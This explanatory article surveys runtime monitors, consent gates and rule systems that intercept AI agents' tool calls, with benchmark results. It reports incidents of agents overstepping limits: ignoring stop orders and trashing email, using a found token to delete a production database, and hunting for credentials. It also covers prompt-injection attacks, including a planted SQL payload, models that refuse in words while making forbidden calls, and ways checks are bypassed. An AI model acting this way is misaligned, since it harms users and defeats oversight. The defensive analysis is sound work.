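# Runtime monitoring and user consent for AI agents

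## Why put a monitor and a request for consent between an AI agent and its actions?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It requests an operation, such as a shell command, an email or a purchase, reads the result, and requests the next one. These operations change files, accounts and bank balances, and some are irreversible, so developers place checks between the request and its effect. A runtime monitor is software outside the model that examines each proposed tool call and returns a verdict (usually allow, block or ask) before the call runs. A consent gate holds an action until a person approves or denies it.

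An incident from February 2026 shows what can happen when the only check is a sentence in the prompt. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can manage mail and calendars. Her posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces, give the instruction: the agent should "suggest what you would archive or delete", and "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real one the agent posted a plan that began "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. Yue told it to stop, more than once and in different words, and it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran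 to her Mac mini and killed the processes there. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of messages. (The story has grown in the retelling: a speaker at Mobile World Congress, whom Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes, had it deleting the entire inbox.)

Yue attributes the agent's behavior to compaction. Every language model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call, and everything the agent reads counts against it, including each email. When the window fills up, the software around the model replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and in Yue's words, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," so the agent kept working on the task without the condition Yue had set.

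Yue's explanation doesn't account for everything. When she asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule, and language models readily agree with what a prompt presupposes. The ignored orders to stop are harder to explain, since she sent them during the deletions. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, according to Yue's readers, OpenClaw's code has a hard-wired response to a plain "stop" message. If they are right, sending only "stop" might have worked where her sentences to the model failed, because ordinary code would have handled it.

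Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the episode in an experiment. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools to list, read and delete mail, and the instruction not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions, so Yue's explanation is plausible, at least for this model. But when the researchers reran the sessions from the same summaries and restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100, down from 30.

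The loss also occurs outside inboxes. Across a wider set of chat, tool-use and research sessions, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of such constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that when frontier agents worked on long tasks, about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction. In real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. This makes sense because an agent can re-read its files to recover the state of the work, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

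Wang and colleagues had a small second model collect the user's constraints and append the list to each summary. This raised retention above 90% and compliance, measured with two-option test questions, to between 93% and 96%. That is probably fine for a formatting preference, but an order not to delete someone's mail would still depend on the model following it.

An instruction in a prompt works only if the text is still in the context and the model acts on it, and either condition can fail. A gate is ordinary software that stores the rule outside the context window. When a delete call arrives, the software checks whether the owner has approved it and blocks it if she hasn't, whatever the model's context contains. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, likewise concludes from the inbox incident that a natural-language instruction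 "is not necessarily an enforced authorization boundary".

### The agent loop

An example shows where a monitor or a request for consent can fit. Suppose a user writes, "Send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to the team." The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes this sentence to the model with a list of available tools. The model generates a tool call, a structured request with named arguments, in this case a file search for "minutes". The harness runs the search and adds the result, say two documents, to the context. The model then generates a second call to send an email, with the recipients, a subject line and one of the two documents as arguments. The harness runs that too, and the email is sent, which is the effect of the call. A confirmation comes back as the result, and the model either generates another call or writes a closing reply to the user.

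InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent as a loop that turns user input into tool calls or replies. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent might make hundreds of calls in a single turn, which can overflow the context window. The user may see little of this. If the agent sent the wrong one of the two documents, the user's first chance to notice is the closing reply, which may well say only that the minutes are on their way.

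The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, so a program placed between the two can read each call and hold it back. There are several places to put such a program, each with different blind spots.

### Why filtering the model's words is not enough

Developers have focused most of their safety training and testing on what models write. Models learn to decline harmful requests, and filters can catch harmful answers. Ideally, a model that refuses a harmful request in words would also refrain from carrying it out.

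An AI agent can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmacy and finance, then pressed them for forbidden data. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorisation before calling any tool, they made the forbidden call but refused in the final reply in 219 runs, about one in twenty. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

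These counts need careful interpretation because the researchers scored the last reply, after all tool calls had finished. A model that fetched patient records and then declined to hand them over therefore counts as a failure. That is arguably a partial success when the call only reads data, but refusing after a payment or deletion does not undo it. Another reason for caution is that one of the two researchers maintains Edictum, the open-source library they used both to block calls and to score them. Their results on blocking are still useful. With enforcement on and a neutral prompt, personal data reached the replies less often in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points, but the rate of attempted forbidden calls did not detectably change.

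Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a stricter comparison on five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They posed 384 harmful requests in matched versions, with and without tools, and looked only at those a model had refused in chat. Once tools were available, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Command R7B had the lowest rate, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate reflects how seldom it used tools. The versions with tools named the tools explicitly, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Small open models may also be a poor guide to the strongest current ones.

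Training might close the gap between refusing in writing and refusing to call tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers fine-tuned models on written refusals. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to tool calls, but two other models stopped calling tools even on harmless requests. For now, anyone who wants to control an agent's actions has to examine its tool calls.

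### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It illustrates the first two with cases from Anthropic's internal incident log.

Overeager behaviour is help that goes further than the user would approve. In one case, an agent ran into an authentication error during a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Such behaviour is a form of overreach, which means anything beyond what the user asked for or authorised, even if it serves the user's goal. It is hard to catch because nothing in it is hostile and each step looks like competent problem-solving.

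An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. Such mistakes are hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic classifies the deletion of remote code branches after a "misinterpreted instruction" as overeagerness, but one could as easily call it a mistake.

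In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the coding assistant Cline, whose developers used an agent to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a performance complaint but contained an instruction to install a particular package. Anyone with a GitHub account could have filed such a report. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official update, and thousands of machines ran OpenClaw with full system access without their owners' consent.

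The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently see this in practice". Since then, OpenAI's agents have carried out what Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, calls an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is no longer reasonable to treat such attacks as hypothetical, though this one doesn't refute Anthropic's statement, which was about Claude. It is also debatable whether the attack is an example of misalignment in this sense, because an agent that pursues an assigned goal far past its limits can do the same damage as one with a goal of its own.

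The loss of Yue's mail doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes, because her agent was pursuing the goal that remained in its summary. A monitor at the tool call doesn't need to identify the cause, and Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action. The cause still affects how well a given monitor works, since a detector that looks for planted instructions will find none in an overeager agent's session.

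### Two errors, and two jobs for consent

A monitor can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because it could get a miss rate of zero by blocking every action, or a false-positive rate of zero by allowing every action.

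The false-negative rate is a share of dangerous calls, while the false-positive rate is a share of harmless ones, so a low false-positive rate can mislead when dangerous calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 20 of them dangerous, under a monitor with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor misses two dangerous calls and blocks the other 18, along with about 100 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks are false alarms.

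The errors also differ in severity. Yan points out that labelling a dangerous tool as harmless may let it bypass the rule meant for it, while the opposite error usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block. This is a reason to err on the side of caution when a label is uncertain, but not so often that the interruptions make people switch the monitor off.

Both definitions assume that somebody knows which actions are dangerous, but often this isn't clear from the call alone. Deleting 500 emails can be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the owner asked for it. Anthropic found this problem when it examined the dangerous actions that its model reviewer, a second model that judges the agent's calls, had let through. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said covered the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR"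 (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

A request for consent gives a person the chance to catch a bad action and to grant the permission that a legitimate action needs. A monitor can catch many bad actions in the person's place, but it cannot grant permission, only infer it from what the user has already said.

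In Yan's user study, participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Yan measured separately how much of this overreach each permission design blocked and how many of the required actions went through. Both measures are necessary because someone who approves every request completes all the required work but stops no overreach. When most requests are harmless, people can easily lose attention and start approving everything, a problem called approval fatigue.

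## How does a runtime intercept an agent's actions?

Where a designer places a runtime monitor largely determines how much information it can get about each action and which actions it misses.

### One tool call, from proposal to log entry

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) introduce their open-source monitor, Aegis, with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and someone has planted an instruction in one of the comments. The model responds by calling a database tool with the argument `SELECT * FROM users; DROP TABLE audit_log; --`, which reads the list of users and then deletes the audit log table.

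At this point the call is only a proposal, and nothing has reached the database. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built around this separation, in which the model generates proposals and only the host application (the program that contains the agent) can authorise them.

An agent's program usually reaches the model through a client library, and Aegis modifies that library while the program runs. When a response from the model contains a tool call, the modified library suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The developer only has to add two lines of code to set this up.

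The server then gathers the context for a verdict. Aegis extracts all text from the arguments, through up to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker could bury a command deeper than a simple check would look. If the arguments exceed its limits, Aegis treats the call as suspicious. It bases its verdict mostly on the call itself. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for runtime monitors, also calls for the user's original request (where available), the agent's earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data it has read. This added context matters when harmless calls add up to a harmful sequence. An agent may have permission to read customer records and permission to email a partner, but a monitor with no record of the reading can't recognise the email as a possible leak.

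Aegis compares the extracted text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a second command appended to a database query, and then applies the operator's written rules. It allows calls of low or medium risk, blocks calls that violate a rule, and holds high-risk calls for a person to review.

The harness runs an allowed call as usual, but a blocked call never reaches the tool. If Aegis holds the call, the agent stays paused and Aegis checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has decided.

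The agent's loop can't continue without a result, so when the monitor blocks a call, it returns a message in place of the tool's output. In the Aegis demonstration, the agent then told the user that its request had failed and why. Giving the reason is useful because an agent that receives only an error may look for a way around it. Errico gives the example of an agent that responds to a permission denial by searching for other credentials, as also happened in the first of Anthropic's two incidents.

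Finally, Aegis logs its decision in a signed entry that includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry. If anyone later alters an entry, the hashes no longer match. Calls that never reached Aegis are not logged.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond. The researchers drew the attacks from documented techniques, which Aegis's patterns also describe, so blocking all 48 mainly confirms that the patterns work as written. The researchers acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The attacks also don't include overreach, such as an agent that empties an inbox with ordinary delete calls.

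Prempti applies the same sequence to Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. It is an experimental extension of Falco, an established tool that detects suspicious behaviour on servers. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Claude Code triggers Prempti before each tool call, and Prempti passes the call to Falco, whose rules produce a verdict. When a rule blocks a call, the agent receives the rule's explanation and can pass it on to the user. Prempti also has a monitor mode, which logs verdicts without enforcing them. CNCF recommends starting in this mode so that developers can learn what their agent normally accesses before they block anything. CNCF gives no figures on how many dangerous calls Prempti catches.

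### Verdicts beyond allow and block

Aegis and Prempti both have the usual three verdicts of allow, deny and ask, under slightly different names. AARM calls asking "step-up" and adds two more verdicts, which let a monitor modify a call or defer it.

A runtime can modify a call by running it with different arguments, for example with an outside address removed from an email's recipients. This may save a legitimate action that has one bad detail. But the runtime should report the change to the agent, or the agent will carry on as though the outside recipient had received the email.

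Deferring suspends a call because the monitor doesn't yet have enough information to allow or deny it. AARM requires this in three situations: a rule depends on information that the session doesn't yet contain, two rules of equal priority conflict, or the monitor's confidence score (if it computes one) falls below a set threshold. Suppose a rule prohibits emailing confidential files and nobody has classified the attachment. The monitor could hold the email while a scanner classifies the file, then decide without interrupting the user.

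When the monitor defers a call, AARM requires it to suspend the agent's next call too if that call depends on the deferred one's result, while unrelated calls should go ahead. A limit on the number of suspended calls keeps them from piling up, and if the missing information never arrives, the monitor denies the call by default. Errico specifies what a monitor must do but doesn't build or test one, and lists fatigue from too many deferrals as an open problem.

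### Where to intercept

A hook is a point at which the harness runs extra code before it carries out a tool call. Prempti uses one, and Aegis creates something similar by modifying the client library. The code receives the tool's name and arguments in an easily interpreted form, and it can have access to the conversation, including the user's request. A hook is therefore the best place to judge whether an action fits that request.

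A hook's weakness is that it receives a command but no information about the command's effects. If an agent runs `python3 setup.py`, the hook receives the same text whether the script installs a package or wipes a disk. CNCF gives a similar example, in which an agent compiles a program and runs it as `./main`. Prempti receives both commands, but nothing about what the program then does. A monitor could also read the script, but the script may load other files or download code when it runs.

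Another option is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards the calls it permits. Proxies have become easier to build because many tools now share the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and use tools. As Microsoft describes it, the agent's software connects to a tool server, receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and sends the model's calls to that server to run. MCP has no built-in step that checks whether the agent may make a given call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adds that step as a proxy that can allow a call, deny it or require approval.

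A proxy can also inspect material that a hook on outgoing calls doesn't receive, such as tool descriptions. These go straight into the model's context, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. Microsoft's proxy scans the descriptions before the model reads them, and also scans the tools' responses. But Microsoft's toolkit judges each call separately and doesn't yet detect harmful sequences of individually permitted calls. Errico points out that a proxy also doesn't have the user's request unless the agent's software passes it along, and that it misses everything that doesn't use the protocol, including shell commands, local file access and direct web requests.

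A network gateway handles all traffic that leaves the machine, whichever program opened the connection. It can therefore stop `setup.py` from uploading files to an unknown address even if the hook let the script run. Most traffic is encrypted, however, so unless the operator sets up the gateway to decrypt it, the gateway can read a request's destination but not its contents. It also can't stop a program from deleting local files, because that creates no traffic.

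The operating system's sandbox applies to every program the agent starts, including scripts and compiled programs that a hook can't look into. If the sandbox makes a folder read-only, no script running in the sandbox can delete the folder's contents unless the operating system has a flaw. Errico rates this level as the hardest to bypass but also as the one that provides the least context. The operating system receives requests such as "open this file" or "connect to this address" with no indication of what the user wanted. It can't tell whether an agent is deleting old test data at the owner's request or tidying the same folder when the owner didn't want it to. AARM therefore doesn't accept a monitor that works only at this level.

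A hook can evaluate what a command means, and a sandbox limits the damage when the hook gets it wrong, so it makes sense to combine them. When an agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, customers depend on the vendor to offer a hook and have to trust the vendor's claim that every call passes through it.

### Complete mediation and failing closed

A monitor can only guarantee that a forbidden action won't happen if every way of producing its effect goes through the monitor. Security engineers call this property complete mediation. It's hard to achieve with agents because they often have several ways of doing the same thing. An agent whose email tool is blocked may be able to write a short script that sends the message. Yuan and colleagues therefore limit Aegis's protection to calls that go through the modified library.

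The designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor crashes, runs out of time or can't interpret a call. A monitor that fails closed blocks the call or asks a person, whereas one that fails open lets the call run. Failing open leaves calls unchecked during an outage, which an attacker may be able to cause on purpose. AARM therefore forbids any mode in which calls bypass the rules because the monitor is unavailable. This is stricter than its own description of monitors inside the agent's program, which allows either setting but recommends failing closed.

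The drawback of failing closed is that the agent stops working whenever the monitor does. This is easy to accept for payments and deletions. For an agent that mostly reads files, the operator might reasonably let reads continue while the monitor is down and block only the actions that change something, provided the files contain nothing secret.

### An external check when the model keeps trying

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) separately measures how often models attempt a forbidden call and how often the call runs. Leong published the paper in August and substantially corrected it in October.

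Leong planted a record in the agent's memory with a false claim of authority to order a deletion. Software outside the model would run a deletion only with a valid token, a signed permit that states which operation it covers and where. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in every trial. Each condition had between 316 and 450 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted it. The external check rejected every attempt, so no deletion ran.

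That zero follows from the design, and Leong describes it as true "by construction". The software runs a deletion only with a valid token, however often the model tries, so the test could only have revealed a programming error. The attempt rates are the informative result, because they show how little protection the first three models would have provided on their own. The check also interfered little with authorised deletions, which went through in about 98% of trials for those three models.

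Attempt rates depend heavily on the setup. When Leong tested 15 models with newly generated attacks and a system prompt that prohibited deletion, the models attempted deletion in only 1.76% of trials. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that current models nearly always obey forged orders. The case for an external check is that attempt rates vary too much between models, prompts and dates for an operator to rely on them being low.

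The October version also reports a test with real files and three models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some trials, the agent held a token for deletions in a single folder, while a record in its memory contained text urging it to delete something. The models tried 83 times to delete files outside the folder, and the check stopped every attempt. In 34 of these, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted folder that points to a location outside it. For comparison, Leong also ran a simpler check that looked only at the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. Even a correctly placed external check can therefore fail if it examines a file's name rather than its actual location.

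When the planted instruction named a file inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials. The check worked as specified, but a valid token shows only that the agent may delete files in that folder, not that the owner wants this particular file deleted.

The test also produced a small example of incomplete mediation. Three of Gemini's calls named a code-running tool that the check didn't cover. No code ran because the test environment returned a dummy response, but in a live system an agent could have used such a tool to get around the check.

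Leong's figures warrant some caution. The October version comes without code or data and withdraws the August version's statement that both were public. No other researcher has replicated the results.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single request and led to a 30-hour outage.

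Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, confirms the central facts. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the agent used a long-lived token it had found on a developer's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the staging task needed. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, then immediately deleted the volume (the disk that held the database). Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

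A monitor could have acted at two moments: when the agent read the token, and when it sent the request to delete.

| Place of the check | When the agent read the token | When the agent sent the request |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Could block the read, if a rule covered the file | Could block a command that visibly deletes a volume, but not a script that hides it |
| Proxy in front of tool servers | No part in reading local files | Could block the request only if it went through a tool server |
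| Network gateway | No part in reading local files | Could block all requests to Railway, or only deletions if it decrypts traffic |
| Operating system's sandbox | Could keep the file out of reach | Could cut off the network, but not single out deletions |
| Railway's own API | No part in reading local files | Could refuse, delay or require confirmation, however the request arrived |

The simplest remedy was to keep the token out of the agent's reach at the earlier moment, so that nobody would have had to recognise a dangerous request in time. Prempti's default rules, for example, block access to common credential locations and flag files outside the project folder. Whether they would have helped here depends on where the developer had left the token. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion without any monitor, because Railway would have rejected the request.

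At the later moment, a proxy would probably have been useless, because the agent appears to have used the token directly with Railway's API. A network gateway could have blocked Railway altogether, but that would also have blocked the staging task if it needed access to Railway. A hook could have stopped the request if the command was readable and a rule covered this kind of deletion. It could also have asked the developer, who would presumably have said no.

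Railway was best placed to catch the request, because every volume deletion has to go through it, whichever agent or script sends the request. It already had a safeguard, but only for deletions through its website, where customers had 48 hours to recover a volume. In the post, Crane complains that the API allowed the same deletion "with zero confirmation". Another customer had run into this before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, the customer asks for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee explains that the recovery window doesn't apply to deletions through the API.

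Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. The delay doesn't require anyone to tell good deletions from bad ones, so it has no false negatives or false positives in the usual sense. It wouldn't have kept PocketOS online while the database was missing, and nothing comparable exists for an email that has already arrived. Railway has also added a check on who is making the request, at least for individual files. According to the documentation for Railway's command-line program, the command for deleting files from a volume "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". This check helps only if the program recognises the agent and the agent has no other way to delete the file.

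## How do written rules decide what an agent may do?

Written rules are the most predictable way for a monitor to decide what to do with a tool call it has intercepted. Each rule pairs a condition that ordinary code can test with a response for when the condition holds. Engineers call this deterministic enforcement because the same call with the same facts always gets the same verdict. A language model that judges calls may give different verdicts on the same call and facts.

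### The parts of a rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small programming language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that makes the monitor consult the rule, such as a payment the agent is about to make. A predicate is a true-or-false test, and the rule applies only if all its predicates are true. The enforcement is the monitor's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run some other action that the rule names, or have the model reconsider its plan.

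In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so these payments should go through without fuss, but the user may also know other people called Bob. Here is the rule in plain pseudocode, with family members identified by account number:

```
RULE inspect_transfer
  TRIGGER    the agent is about to call transfer(account, amount)
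  PREDICATE  account is not on the user's list of family accounts
  ENFORCE    ask the user; run the call only if the user approves
END
```

Suppose the son's account is number 4471, which is on the list, and the agent proposes `transfer(4471, 100)`. The call matches the trigger, so the monitor tests the predicate. The predicate is false, so the rule doesn't apply and the payment goes through without interruption.

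Now suppose the agent searches the user's contacts for "Bob", picks a new colleague with that name, and proposes `transfer(9020, 100)`. This time the predicate is true, so the monitor pauses the agent and asks the user. The user notices the mistake and declines, so the bank never receives the request.

The predicate is the hardest part to get right, because somebody has to write the code that decides who counts as family. If that code compared first names instead of account numbers, both Bobs would pass. The trigger can also be too narrow. A payment through another tool, such as `pay_invoice`, wouldn't trigger this rule, and AgentSpec runs any call that no rule covers.

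Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, using rules they wrote from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The paper reports a detection rate above 90%, which fits these counts if one excludes two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses involved side channels, where code leaks secrets indirectly, such as through its timing. Acting as the user, the researchers then let 58 of the 333 flagged programs, about one in six, run because they were harmless. The test included only risky requests, so it didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming work.

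A test on robot agents included both hazardous and safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule prevented 96 hazardous scenarios by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet. Such a list is much easier to write than a list of everything that water can damage.

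### Allowing only what the task needs

The pouring rule is an example of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to all of an agent's tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule may allow the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. The monitor checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. If a Progent policy omits a case, the agent can't do something it should be able to do, whereas the same omission in AgentSpec lets a call run unchecked.

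A fixed list of permissions rarely suits an agent, because the agent may learn what a task requires only after starting it. In Progent's running example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's list includes posting a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy must expand to allow the tasks on Alice's list but not the planted instruction, even though the agent found both in emails.

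Progent uses a language model to write the initial policy from the user's request and to propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then checks whether each proposed change would allow any call that the current policy does not. If it would, the change requires approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. The planted email may therefore fool the model into proposing a new permission, but the permission takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

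Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. To simulate a careless user, the approver in this test accepted every expansion, so the solver blocked nothing. The improvement came from the permissions the model chose, and the initial policy alone cut the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

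According to Shi and colleagues, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. They acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

### Requiring one call before another

Some actions are acceptable only after another action. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, should authenticate a customer before it reads that customer's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C for rules of this kind. In simplified form, the rule in this example is:

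```
BEFORE   get_order_details(order)
REQUIRE  an earlier call to find_user_id_by_email
         that returned the ID of the order's owner
```

Agent-C records every tool call in a session, with its arguments and results, and can look up facts such as an order's owner in a shop's database. Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks to return a camera. If the agent tries to open the order immediately, Agent-C finds no earlier identity check and rejects the call. After the agent looks up the customer's email address and receives the order owner's ID, Agent-C allows the same call.

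Agent-C also helps the model find an acceptable call. With open models, it can discard the part that breaks a rule while the model is still generating the call, then have the model try again from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C requests a complete new call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a session has followed the rules so far, any call that Agent-C releases will keep it compliant. Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. For example, a rule may require the agent to close every file it opens, but a monitor that blocks forbidden calls can't force the model to make a required one. The proof for whole sessions therefore covers only those that end with every required action done, and Agent-C marks the others as errors.

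The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the company's rules in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. With Agent-C, both figures rose to 100%. In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer pressed for something forbidden, such as another person's order details. Claude carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it. The perfect compliance is largely a result of the design, because the researchers scored the agents against the same policies that Agent-C enforced.

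With Agent-C enforcing the rules, Claude's completion rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline tasks, so the rules did not lower completion in these tests. Other deterministic gates have also raised task success. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent broke no rule, which favours an agent that can't break one. Agent-C also made tasks slower. With the open model Qwen3-32B, tasks without an adversarial customer took an average of 480 seconds instead of 333.

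### Tracking where data came from

An agent can call permitted tools in the right order and still send a payment to an account number that an attacker planted in an invoice. To catch this, a monitor must track where data came from, which is called its provenance.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) converts each proposed tool call into a short form with fixed fields, which record, for example, whether the task permits this tool, whether the call sends data outside, and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. Ordinary code fills in the fields it can read directly from the call and the session's history. A language model fills in the fields that require understanding text, but it can only choose from a fixed set of values. Fixed rules then determine whether the call may run. One rule blocks any outbound action that derives from planted content, whatever the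 user's task.

CaMeL separates trusted from untrusted information earlier, when the agent makes its plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that turns the user's request into a Python program, and a separate "quarantined" model that processes untrusted data but can't change the program. Suppose a user writes, "Send the minutes to the address in Anna's last email." The program might find Anna's email, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the minutes there. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no step for that.

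An attacker could still try to substitute a different address. CaMeL guards against this with information-flow control, which restricts where data may go based on its source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the software running the program tracks each value's source and checks the security policy before every tool call. In the example, the software would record that the address came from an email, and a policy could forbid sending confidential minutes to an address from that source.

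These designs can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov, Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose legitimate tasks often depend on instructions the agent finds while working. These are their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, with completion rates measured in runs without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
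|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped the 6% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent's task completion rate fell by 12 percentage points. Users face this higher risk of failure on every task, while ActGov helps only when somebody has planted an instruction. The trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that handles bank accounts but not for one that organises recipes. The drop in completed tasks also varied with the model. On AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash completed two-thirds of its tasks with or without ActGov.

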